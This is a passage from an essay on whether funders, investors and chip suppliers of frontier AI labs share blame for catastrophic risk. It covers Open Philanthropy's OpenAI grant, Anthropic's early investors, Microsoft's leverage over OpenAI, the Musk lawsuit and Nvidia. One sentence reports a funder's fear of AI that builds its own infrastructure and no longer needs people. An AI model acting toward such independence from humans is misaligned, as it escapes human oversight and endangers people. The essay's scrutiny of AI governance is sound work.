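The fourth premise is harder to assess because boards work in private. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but conceded that any director's influence is hard to establish. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their makers intend, over the next four years. One supporter of the grant thought this promise had made the grant worthwhile. But if the computing power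 that labs use grows about 4.2-fold a year, as another commentator assumed, it will multiply by more than 300 in four years, and the promised share will be less than a tenth of one per cent of what OpenAI uses at the end. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team assigned to the alignment work.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude while it dealt with safety concerns is weak evidence of Tallinn's influence, because the company's founders cared about safety before he funded it. He was disappointed in 2023 when none of the labs he had funded signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause.

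Open Philanthropy built one useful protection into its grant. It paid in yearly instalments, planned informal yearly reviews, and said that renewal would depend on whether OpenAI was a positive force or the foundation's involvement was helping it become one. The foundation could therefore withhold later payments, which an investor who pays for shares upfront cannot do.

### Would somebody else have paid?

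The first premise is the replaceability argument, that these companies would have gone ahead without the funders' money. Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it would either have run short of money sooner and held its next fundraising before 2019, or received more from its other donors. Tallinn is equally confident that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic, possibly on better terms for the founders.

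Critics answered that even if the lab would have existed without the grant, it would have had less to spend. One of them compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough, $30 million gives a lab with no other money a 26% chance. For a lab that already has $300 million, it raises the chance from about 95.1% to 96.4%. In this model, a grant does less harm the more money the lab can get elsewhere. OpenAI's original donors had pledged up to $1 billion, which supports Moskovitz's argument. But the lab seems to have spent only about $32 million in 2017, since its $7.9 million cloud bill was reportedly a quarter of its expenses. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was nearly a third of that.

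The replaceability excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will", is old. Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, observed that most people don't take it very seriously, but that it is hard to refute if one judges acts mainly by their consequences. He distinguished it from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter, and argued against that second excuse with a story. A hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers are as hungry as before.

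The bean example is a good reply to an investor who says that his part of a $124 million round was tiny, but it doesn't answer one who says that another investor was ready to take his place.

Bernard Williams's chemist George faces that second situation. George needs a job to support his young family, and an older colleague can get him one in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that refusing won't make the job or the laboratory go away, and that the next candidate would pursue the work with more zeal. Williams uses the case in *Against Utilitarianism* to challenge anyone who thinks that only outcomes matter, because such a person should tell George to take the job. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) sets out Williams's two objections, that utilitarianism makes George responsible for what the other chemist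 would do and that it asks him to set aside the commitments that make his life his own.

Wei Dai's refusal resembles George's. He has said he wanted to avoid getting personally involved in something he thought increased the risk. Tallinn resembles a George who takes the job to keep the zealot out, except that a reluctant chemist may work slowly, whereas Tallinn's dollars bought as many chips as anyone else's would have. If a cautious investor takes a careless one's place in one lab, the careless investor can also put the same $10 million into a rival, and the industry ends up with more money. Displacing him helps only if the cautious investor later uses his votes or profits in ways the careless one would not have.

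In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit attacked the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. He imagined two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, and proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. This principle applies to the members of a funding round, each of whom could say that the others would have covered his share. It applies less easily to a lone funder, because the people who would have replaced him did not invest.

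In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argued that an act with almost no chance of mattering can still have bad expected consequences. If a butcher orders chickens 25 at a time, a customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so on average she causes one extra chicken to be ordered. Likewise, suppose a lab needs $100 million to rent chips and collects it in $10 million cheques. If each funder has a one in ten chance of writing the cheque that reaches the target, the expected effect of each cheque is the full $10 million of chip rental.

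Mark Budolfson replied in 2019 that real supply chains contain waste and spare stock that absorb small changes, so the chance that a small change has any effect can be far lower than Kagan's arithmetic implies. Labs have slack too, since one that raises only $90 million may rent fewer chips or find the rest elsewhere. Slack matters most for a rich company, so Budolfson's reply is a much stronger defense for buyers of Anthropic's shares in 2026 than for a foundation that covered a third of a lab's budget.

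Julia Nefsky argues in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) that an act can help to bring about an outcome if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail for lack of enough such acts. A cheque written before a funding round fills meets that condition even if the round would have filled without it, but an order for shares in an offering that already has orders for several times the shares available does not. Kutz, as we saw, would drop the requirement of making a difference altogether.

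Nefsky's account fits the early funders best. When they paid, nobody could be certain that the labs would get enough money, so they helped, even if we are confident that the labs would have been funded without them. They may still have been right to help, depending on the other premises.

### A $10 million cheque

Suppose Nadia, who fears AI, can put $10 million into a new lab. The change she makes to the chance of catastrophe is roughly

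(1 − p) × d × h − q × b

where p is the probability that another investor would replace her cheque, and d is the number of months the lab would lose if nobody did. For each month the lab gains, the chance of catastrophe rises by h. The second half covers her influence: q is the probability that, as a shareholder, she changes an important decision that her replacement would have left alone, and b is how far the chance of catastrophe falls if she does.

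Let p be 90%, d six months, h 0.01 percentage points, q 2% and b half a percentage point. The speed-up then adds 0.1 × 6 × 0.01 = 0.006 points of risk, and her influence removes 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 points. Investing therefore lowers the risk by 0.004 points, which means 320,000 fewer expected deaths among 8 billion people. These numbers are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the result.

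| What changes | Risk added (points) | Risk removed (points) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.006 | 0.010 | Invest |
| Replacement is 70% likely | 0.018 | 0.010 | Decline |
| The delay would be 12 months | 0.012 | 0.010 | Decline |
| Her chance of changing a decision is 0.5% | 0.006 | 0.0025 | Decline |
| Replacement is certain | 0 | 0.010 | Invest |
| Replacement is certain, but her good name brings the lab forward by two months | 0.020 | 0.010 | Decline |

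With the other numbers fixed, the verdict reverses when the probability of replacement falls below about 83%, or when Nadia's chance of changing a decision falls below 1.2%. Someone who thinks the lab is safer than its rivals will say h is negative, because the lab's progress lowers the overall risk. On that view, she should invest in every row, even if she has little influence.

Nobody can measure h, and p is a guess about what strangers would have done. Nadia has much better evidence about q, because she can read the terms before she signs. If they give her no vote and no right to information, q is close to zero, and declining is better even if there is only a small chance that her cheque speeds up the lab. That was Wei Dai's position. Tallinn, who led the round and could have had a seat, had a stronger case for investing.

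In the table's last row, the harm comes from the reassurance given by someone well known for worrying about AI. Another investor could replace Nadia's money, but an indifferent venture capitalist couldn't provide that reassurance.

### Endorsement

*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that OpenAI gave Open Philanthropy a board seat mainly in return for its endorsement. Hoffman reasoned that if the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI was getting something else for the seat, most obviously approval from people known for worrying about AI. By his count, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. The premise that the money didn't matter looks doubtful if $10 million was nearly a third of OpenAI's spending for a year, but OpenAI could have wanted both the money and the approval.

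Approval matters because it attracts staff. One critic of Anthropic's investors claimed that much of the company's early talent joined because safety-minded people seemed to endorse it, and that this explained a very large part of its value. A defender of the OpenAI grant guessed that OpenAI employees who shared Open Philanthropy's concerns had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. He didn't think the grant had caused most of them to work there, and he still judged it a success. If his guess is roughly right, any effect funders had on recruitment could easily outweigh the effect of their money.

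Tallinn accepts that investing signals approval, and says this gave him pause before he invested. He considers it plausible but unclear that naming like-minded investors helped Anthropic recruit. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. He also concedes a fair criticism from functional decision theory, which he uses loosely to mean choosing a policy for everyone in a similar position. If all the wealthy people who feared AI had refused to invest, Anthropic would have lost the whole group's approval, which no single refusal could achieve. Wei Dai doubts that human decisions are linked closely enough for this argument to work, and bases his own refusal on ordinary moral intuitions.

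Some people argued to Wei Dai that an investor could fund a lab and publicly disown its plans, and that his own share would have been trivial. The critic of the Anthropic investors replied that a backer who criticises a lab tends to be excluded from later rounds, and that founders generally expect investors to stay polite.

### A stake that grows

At a valuation of $1 billion, Nadia's $10 million buys 1% of the lab. Anthropic was planning to raise money at $170 billion when Wei Dai described his refusal. At that valuation, her stake would be worth $850 million if later rounds had halved it to 0.5%. If Congress then considered a safety law that would cut the company's value by a fifth, the law would cost her $170 million. She might still support it, but her judgement on AI policy would no longer be disinterested, and people who knew her as an independent voice would have reason to discount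 what she said. Wei Dai said he stayed out partly because he feared becoming biased towards Anthropic.

Personal ties can create the same problem even when a funder owns no shares. When Open Philanthropy made its grant, Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The foundation disclosed these ties. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, although he thinks humanity is handling the arrival of advanced AI about as badly as possible (Wiblin, 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*).

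Tallinn sees the growth of his stake as a point in favour of his policy, which is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that this works as a hedge, because his fortune grows in the scenarios where AI advances fastest and safety work is most needed. Grants on one list associated with him rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says the list omits about half of his giving. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and he admits that the policy doesn't work well if powerful AI comes very soon. Anthropic's listing in 2026 should make selling easier, but the money is useful only if there is still time to spend it. In a later interview with the podcaster Steve Hsu, Tallinn said he fears AI that can build its own infrastructure and no longer needs people.

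### Should backers face public condemnation?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks people who fear AI have been far too polite. He wants them to stigmatise those who lead, staff, fund and defend the industry, and to welcome back only those who quit and speak out. Part of his argument is that the public will not believe warnings of extinction from people who stay friendly with those responsible, since a parent who believed somebody was endangering her children would denounce him.

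Others who share his alarm disagree about what to condemn. One respondent distinguished evil work from evil people, arguing that calling people evil ends the conversation that might change their minds. An OpenAI alignment researcher said that the comparisons with Nazi officials in the discussion did not make him want to talk to the people making them. Some also fear that such language could encourage violence.

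In a separate argument about the OpenAI grant, one commentator thought Open Philanthropy's critics should copy the aviation and healthcare industries, which investigate accidents without blaming individuals so that people will admit what went wrong. One reply is that an airline can run such an inquiry because it has authority over its pilots, but nobody has that authority over a billionaire's foundation. The proposed compromise was a public apology, but Karnofsky has not made one that concedes the main charge. He accepts that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, but he considers it highly debatable that OpenAI has been a negative force and thinks it was important to have a part in its early decisions.

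Lepora and Goodin's knowledge condition gives some support to condemning these funders, since hardly anyone else funding AI labs in 2017 or 2021 knew the arguments better. A venture capitalist who had never thought about extinction might be less blameworthy, though he could be at fault for not finding out. But the early funders did not share the purpose of building AI as fast as possible, and they took the risk seriously enough to pay for research on it. They have also answered their critics in public, which most AI investors have never had to do. If critics mainly condemn the backers who explain themselves, future backers will learn to say nothing.

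One of Tallinn's critics more usefully asked him to publish his concerns about a company before investing in it. Engineers considering jobs there could then judge the company for themselves, and its managers could be asked to respond to the concerns. A founder might refuse money on those terms, and the investor would then know before paying how much influence he could expect to have.

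## Microsoft's control over OpenAI

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and got a seat on its board. By the end of 2024, Microsoft had invested more than 400 times as much and had never appointed a director, yet it had gained far more influence over the company, mostly through contracts for computing power and technology. Competition regulators in Britain and the United States have examined that influence, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk made some of Microsoft's internal emails public. This evidence helps show what counts as power over a lab and whether that power makes a backer more responsible.

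### What Microsoft paid and what it got

Microsoft began as a sponsor of OpenAI, then purely a non-profit, giving it cheap computing power in 2016 in exchange for public acknowledgment, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Musk's lawsuit. It first invested in July 2019, a few months after OpenAI had set up a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control. Microsoft's return on each investment was capped, and any profit above investors' caps was to go to the non-profit.

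| Date | Invested | Ceiling on return | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Microsoft became the only supplier of cloud computing, got a one-year exclusive licence to sell one model, and could appoint a director to the non-profit's board |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Microsoft agreed to build more supercomputers and got wider rights to sell the technology |
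| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | Its rights to the technology grew again, but it lost the right to appoint a director |
| Late 2024 | $750 million | Not public | OpenAI raised billions from other investors in the same round |

The first three ceilings add up to $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion that Microsoft put in.

Much of this money came back to Microsoft as sales. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes "circular spending", in which a lab promises to spend a large part of an investment on the investor's own cloud services. If an investor puts $10 billion into a lab that must spend $7 billion of it on the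 investor's cloud, and the service costs the investor $4 billion to provide, the investor's net cost is only $7 billion. One cloud company noted internally that it could sell the computing capacity to others or use it itself if its lab couldn't pay. These terms make backing a risky lab cheaper than it looks. The investor also knows what its money buys, because it supplies the computers.

Until 2025 OpenAI had to run all its work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. That January the companies agreed to give Microsoft first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could go elsewhere only for what Microsoft declined to provide. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. This allowed Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres. Microsoft remained the only host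 for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their products.

OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation later in 2025, a type of company that must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' returns. A non-binding memorandum of September 2025 allowed for Microsoft to convert its investments into a stake in the new company, and OpenAI planned to issue ordinary shares, whose returns are not capped. An investor who has nearly reached a profit cap gains little from a further gamble, whereas an ordinary shareholder gains from every extra dollar of value and, like Maria in the earlier example, can lose no more than the shares are worth. The restructuring therefore gave OpenAI's investors more reason to favour risk.

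### November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the announcement. On the evening of 19 November, Microsoft said it had hired him to lead a new research lab. The next day, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him there unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft publicly confirmed on the morning of 21 November that it would hire any of them who wanted to join, and OpenAI announced Altman's return that evening.

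These events led the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, to investigate whether Microsoft had taken control of OpenAI. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA, which had read both companies' internal documents, calls Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of what happened. It thought Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft's support, but that his own efforts and those of OpenAI's executives and staff also mattered. Microsoft also had a say, through Altman, in who should sit on the new board, though not a decisive one.

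Besides showing support, the job offers probably made the employees' threat to resign much more credible, because Microsoft had promised to hire them all. Microsoft also backed Altman after hearing mostly from his side. The CMA found that Microsoft's executives talked chiefly to Altman and other senior people at OpenAI and had very little direct contact with the directors. With $13 billion at stake, Microsoft could have asked the directors for their reasons before it undercut them.

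Microsoft's defenders can point out that Altman's return kept OpenAI under a non-profit board. Had he not returned, OpenAI might have collapsed, and most of its researchers would then have moved to a Microsoft subsidiary with no such board. But the researchers had that option partly because Microsoft had offered to hire them.

In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to meetings of OpenAI's non-profit board. It gave up the right in July 2024.

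### Which rights count as power

Under British merger law, a company has "material influence" over another if it can influence how the other behaves in the marketplace, and "de facto control" if it can decide that behaviour. Microsoft acknowledged having material influence over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that Microsoft had no such influence, but later gave examples of how Microsoft had used its potential leverage over five critical inputs. The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

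The officials looked at what Microsoft could do in practice, and its formal rights mattered least. The main question was whether OpenAI depended on something that Microsoft could withhold. Microsoft also invested in Mistral, a French AI lab, and the CMA accepted that it had no material influence over that company, according to the law firm Weil.

| Source of power | What Microsoft had | Could it have made OpenAI more careful? |
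|---|---|---|
| Board | A right to appoint a director until 2023, which it never used, and later an observer for about seven months | A director could have voted, an observer could not |
| Investor's vetoes | Protection for its investment, including some leverage over the restructuring | Only when OpenAI needed its consent |
| Computing | Sole supply until January 2025, then first refusal on new capacity | Yes, while OpenAI had nowhere else to go |
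| Technology | A licence to use OpenAI's models and some influence over its deals with other companies | It could hold models back from Microsoft's own products |

Some of this influence shows in particular deals. In early 2023 OpenAI talked to Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI also made a deal with Apple, found new investors, and launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's own business customers. The CMA redacted many of its other examples to protect commercial secrets, so outsiders can't tell how often Microsoft got its way.

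The CMA's finding has limited bearing on catastrophic risk because it concerned who decided OpenAI's commercial policy, which covers products, partners and markets. The CMA found that OpenAI itself decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. Microsoft therefore had proven influence over how OpenAI made money, but its influence over how carefully OpenAI tested its models is much less clear.

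Commercial terms can still affect when a model comes out. In at least one partnership the FTC studied, the lab could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. The FTC's staff did not name the companies. The clause presumably exists to stop the lab from favouring its own customers, but it might also let the cloud company delay a release it thought unsafe.

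### Why power adds responsibility

If Microsoft's engineers had thought in 2023 that OpenAI's next training run was dangerous, Microsoft could have offered extra computing power on condition that outside experts test the model first. OpenAI needed additional agreements to get more computing power and could not buy it elsewhere without Microsoft's permission, so it would have had to accept the condition, give up the extra capacity or fight over the contract. Microsoft could not simply have switched off the machines, because it had promised to deliver a series of supercomputers. If it set the same condition today, OpenAI could take more of its business to other suppliers. Now that Microsoft has less control, it has less of a duty to use it, but it is still answerable for how it used its control between 2019 and 2025.

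Power over decisions also makes a backer partly responsible for them. Lepora and Goodin count a helper's part in the planning towards blame for complicity. Someone who helps to make a choice is a source of it, while someone who only pays contributes to whatever others choose. Microsoft helped to settle who would run OpenAI after the directors had decided that Altman should not, though it did not decide what the company would build. If Altman later takes a reckless risk, Microsoft will find it harder than most investors to deny any part in that choice. How much it is to blame will depend on what it could have foreseen in 2023, and it would have foreseen more if it had talked to the directors.

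A backer this involved can't call itself a bystander either. The passer-by who could take Ben's keys has a duty to help, but she might reasonably worry about interfering in a stranger's business. Microsoft met regularly with OpenAI's leaders, built supercomputers with them and took a share of their revenue. After it gave up the observer's seat, it still received information from OpenAI, which promised its partners regular meetings that would cover safety and security. A company that gives its opinion on a lab's commercial deals can hardly claim that giving one on safety would be interfering.

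The evidence the CMA published shows Microsoft using its influence to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. Microsoft may also have raised safety concerns in private, but the CMA's officials were investigating competition and had little reason to record such concerns.

### Investors who avoid influence

If power adds to responsibility, investors can easily reduce theirs by buying non-voting shares, sending nobody to board meetings and not asking what the lab is training. Their money helps the lab just as much, but fewer people are in a position to object.

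Competition law already pushes companies to be less involved in the AI labs they fund. None of the cloud companies told US antitrust agencies about their AI deals in advance, because of how they had structured them, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). A Reuters report cited by FTC staff attributed Microsoft's departure from OpenAI's boardroom to antitrust scrutiny. A moral rule with the same effect would leave labs with rich backers who know little about them and have no power over them.

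Power over a lab can earn an investor credit as well as blame. Suppose Priya and Tom each invest $1 billion in the same lab, which is about to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Testing by outsiders would halve that chance. Priya's shares allow her to delay the release until the tests are done, while Tom's carry no votes. Both have contributed equally to the danger, but Priya acts better than Tom if she insists on the tests, which removes a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster, and worse than him if she stays silent. Nonvoting shares are therefore morally safer only for an investor who doesn't expect to use votes well.

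It also matters whether Tom could have had votes. If the lab offered them and he refused so that nobody could blame him, he gave up the chance to insist on testing, which seems no better than Priya's silence. If the lab would sell him only non-voting shares, he could have influenced it only before he paid, by making his investment conditional on testing or by keeping his money.

For three and a half years, Microsoft had the right to appoint a director to the non-profit's board and did not use it. That looks like Priya's silence, though a Microsoft director would have been in an awkward position, owing loyalty to a charity while their employer profited from its subsidiary.

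### Anthropic's non-voting partners

Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold shares that have no votes except where the law requires them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. These shares generally become ordinary voting shares if the partner sells them to an unconnected buyer. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Members of the public get one vote per share.

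The founders could lose their power. If fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels their special share without paying for it. Public shareholders' votes would then count for much more.

By January 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion, against Microsoft's $13.75 billion in OpenAI. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but by the CMA's test of dependence they still have power over it, and so some responsibility for its decisions. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also has long-term computing contracts that it can't cancel and must pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity. Slowing down would therefore lose it money, which gives its suppliers influence over its pace.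 Each of them probably has less power than Microsoft had as OpenAI's only supplier, because Anthropic can make them compete for its business.

Strategic investors want sales, which is a good reason to deny them votes. In November 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, helped reverse the board's decision to fire the chief executive it was supposed to oversee. An investor who accepts non-voting shares for this reason is agreeing to a safeguard rather than dodging blame. But the safeguard is incomplete, because Microsoft had no vote on the board and used an offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff instead. Amazon and Google, which also have no votes at Anthropic, could make its staff the same offer.

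The founders and trustees carry most of the responsibility for Anthropic's decisions, while its partners are responsible for supplying the money and chips. A partner that invests billions without a vote is trusting particular people to use the money well. It should vet them carefully before paying, because afterwards it can do little about them except through its commercial contracts.

### Musk v. Altman

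Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in August 2024, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust, a duty to use his donations for their intended purpose, by turning a non-profit into a business, and that Microsoft had aided and abetted them. The alleged wrong was a betrayal of donors, so a verdict against Microsoft would not have established that it was complicit in endangering the public. But the case made a court examine what a lab's largest investor knew about a wrong it had allegedly financed.

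Under California law, Musk had to show that Microsoft knew of the breach and gave substantial help or encouragement to the people committing it. A vague suspicion of wrongdoing would not have been enough, though a jury could have inferred knowledge from the circumstances. Musk did not need to prove that Microsoft wanted the breach to happen.

Musk's best evidence came from Microsoft executives. In March 2018, after Altman had told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project so that its leaders could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". In September 2020 Musk complained publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". Notes of a company meeting the next month suggest that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella,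 wanted to think through Musk's view of a "closed openai". Musk also had a document on Altman's plans from 2022, and one aim in it was to remove the non-profit from formal control.

Microsoft replied that nobody had told it of any conditions on Musk's donations. OpenAI had promised in each investment agreement that the deal would not breach its obligations to anyone else. In The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), Microsoft's lawyers add that the company's extensive checks found no conditions, and that Nadella testified that Musk never called him to object at any of three major steps in the partnership.

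Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January 2026 that a jury should weigh this evidence. At that stage she had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Musk, so her ruling was not a finding that Microsoft knew of a breach. She rejected his separate claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself, partly because he had given Microsoft nothing directly.

The moral standard is lower than the legal one. Lepora and Goodin's threshold covers people who are at fault for not knowing about a wrong, and anyone who suspects one ought to ask about it. Scott identified the problem 16 months before Microsoft's first investment. If Microsoft's checks were as thorough as its lawyers say, it did ask, and OpenAI's written promises gave it some reason to stop worrying. But the donors were most likely to know what they had been promised. Microsoft's lawyers stressed that Musk could have phoned Nadella, but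 presumably Nadella could have phoned him too. Nadella knew by October 2020 that Musk was unhappy, and Microsoft invested another $12.75 billion after that.

The jury never ruled on any of this, because on 18 May 2026 its nine members agreed unanimously, after less than two hours' discussion, that Musk had sued too late. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The November 2021 date fits the claim against Microsoft, which Musk sued later than the others. Any harm from before those dates was too old to sue over, so Musk's tweeted complaint of September 2020 was very damaging, and Microsoft's lawyer ended his closing speech by telling the jurors to remember it. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to the Los Angeles Times'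 *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.

Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its donors or whether Microsoft knowingly helped them, though both sides have suggested otherwise. Dechert (2026), the law firm that defended Microsoft, announced that the jury had found OpenAI and its founders not liable for breaching a charitable trust, but did not make clear that the jurors had considered only the timing. According to the Free Press Journal, Musk insisted that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that the only question was when.

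Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Because his antitrust claims against OpenAI were still undecided, he asked Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal early, which OpenAI opposed. In July 2026 the International Business Times still described the appeal as something Musk had vowed to bring. By then his company xAI had filed an appeal against OpenAI in a separate case about trade secrets, which will not settle what Microsoft knew.

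## Nvidia and the comparison with arms sellers

Microsoft had power over OpenAI largely because OpenAI could not buy computing anywhere else. Nvidia, the American company that designs the most widely used AI chips, has less power over any single lab but supplies nearly all of them, directly or through cloud companies. One way to judge such a supplier is to compare it with an arms seller. The main question is then how much a seller must know about a buyer's plans before the sale makes it complicit.

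### Where the chips come from

Training a large model takes an enormous number of simple multiplications, which ordinary processors do too slowly. Anthropic uses specialised chips from four designers. Nvidia and AMD design graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for video games. Google designs TPUs with help from the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon designs Trainium. None of the four owns a factory that could make these chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

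The table groups Anthropic's largest computing contracts, as described in its prospectus, by chip designer. It uses the list in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The Google amount includes a higher minimum from the amended prospectus, which Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Chip designer | Who supplies the chips to Anthropic | Contracted spending |
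|---|---|---|
| Google | Google, Broadcom and other providers | $408 billion to $433 billion |
| Nvidia | SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI business), Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda | About $251 billion |
| Amazon | Amazon | At least $110 billion |
| AMD | AMD | More than $20 billion |

Anthropic, which took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. That figure combines minimum payments, ceilings and estimates, and Anthropic left its own total blank, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The SpaceXAI contract alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

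Nvidia's chips account for a little under a third of the total. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip, partly to avoid depending on any one supplier. If Nvidia refused to supply it, Anthropic could continue, but more slowly and at greater cost. Nvidia therefore has some claim to be replaceable, which is the excuse Tallinn and other early funders relied on. TSMC has a much weaker claim, because all four chip designers depend on it.

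Scarcity weakens Nvidia's claim in the short run. Anthropic wrote that its customers have consistently wanted more computing than it could supply, so it could not quickly replace a lost supplier. But the chips it lost would go to somebody else, perhaps a less careful lab. While chips are scarce, Nvidia has more control over which lab gets ahead than over how much AI computing the world has.

### Following one dollar

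Nvidia also invests in its customers. For example, it agreed to put $10 billion into Anthropic, which rents Nvidia's chips from several cloud companies. Suppose that one of those dollars goes towards Anthropic's contract with Lambda, and that the shares of that dollar shown below are typical.

1. Nvidia pays Anthropic $1 for new shares.
2. Anthropic pays the dollar to Lambda in rent.
3. Lambda spends 60 cents on Nvidia chips and 40 cents on buildings, electricity and its own profit.
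4. Nvidia pays 15 cents to have the chips made and keeps 45 cents.

Nvidia has in effect paid only 55 cents for each dollar's worth of Anthropic's shares, a discount like the one investors get in the circular spending that the FTC's staff described. In practice Lambda would probably borrow to buy the chips and collect the rent over several years, but the money would follow much the same path.

Nvidia gets its discount on the shares only if no other customer would have bought the chips at the same price. If another customer would have, Nvidia would have made the 45 cents anyway, so the shares cost it the full dollar, and its investment helps one lab outbid another. If nobody else wanted the chips, the investment created a sale and put more computing into AI. In that case Nvidia can't defend itself by saying that it only meets demand, because it funded that demand.

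Nvidia's investment in labs that buy its chips also changes its incentives. Besides earning money from chip sales, it gains as a shareholder when a lab's models beat competing labs' models. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, this brings Nvidia closer to sharing the lab's purpose, though neither a vendor nor a shareholder needs to want the lab to take risks.

The loop is small for Anthropic. Nvidia's $10 billion would cover about 4% of the $251 billion that Anthropic may spend on computing with Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic already had plenty of cash before the offering. Forlini reports that Broadcom could provide more, with $42 billion in financing, about a quarter of the $161 billion in rent that Anthropic has agreed to pay it. A supplier's money matters more when investors with nothing to sell to a lab have refused to fund its project, because the supplier can then keep the project going.

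### The argument from arms sales

The comparison with arms sellers can be set out as an argument:

1. A seller may not supply a buyer with the means to commit a grave wrong if it knows that the buyer will commit it.
2. Frontier labs say that their work could end in catastrophe, and the chip makers know this.
3. Therefore chip makers who supply frontier labs share responsibility for the danger.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the rule about sellers concerns a wrong that the buyer will commit, while the labs' warnings concern a harm that may never happen. The argument also needs the premise that a seller may not supply a buyer whose plans carry a serious risk of grave harm, unless something makes the risk acceptable. That premise is so broad that it would raise doubts about selling cars, since some buyers will kill someone with them. We expect more care from arms sellers because of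 what they sell and to whom, so the comparison depends on whether chip makers resemble them in those respects.

Selling AI processors resembles selling arms in several ways. Nobody buys 100,000 processors for general office work, so Nvidia knows who its large buyers are and what they are building. It can't plead ignorance of the danger either, since it agreed to buy Anthropic's shares about three weeks after Anthropic published its warnings. There are also few sellers, so a refusal would at least delay the buyer.

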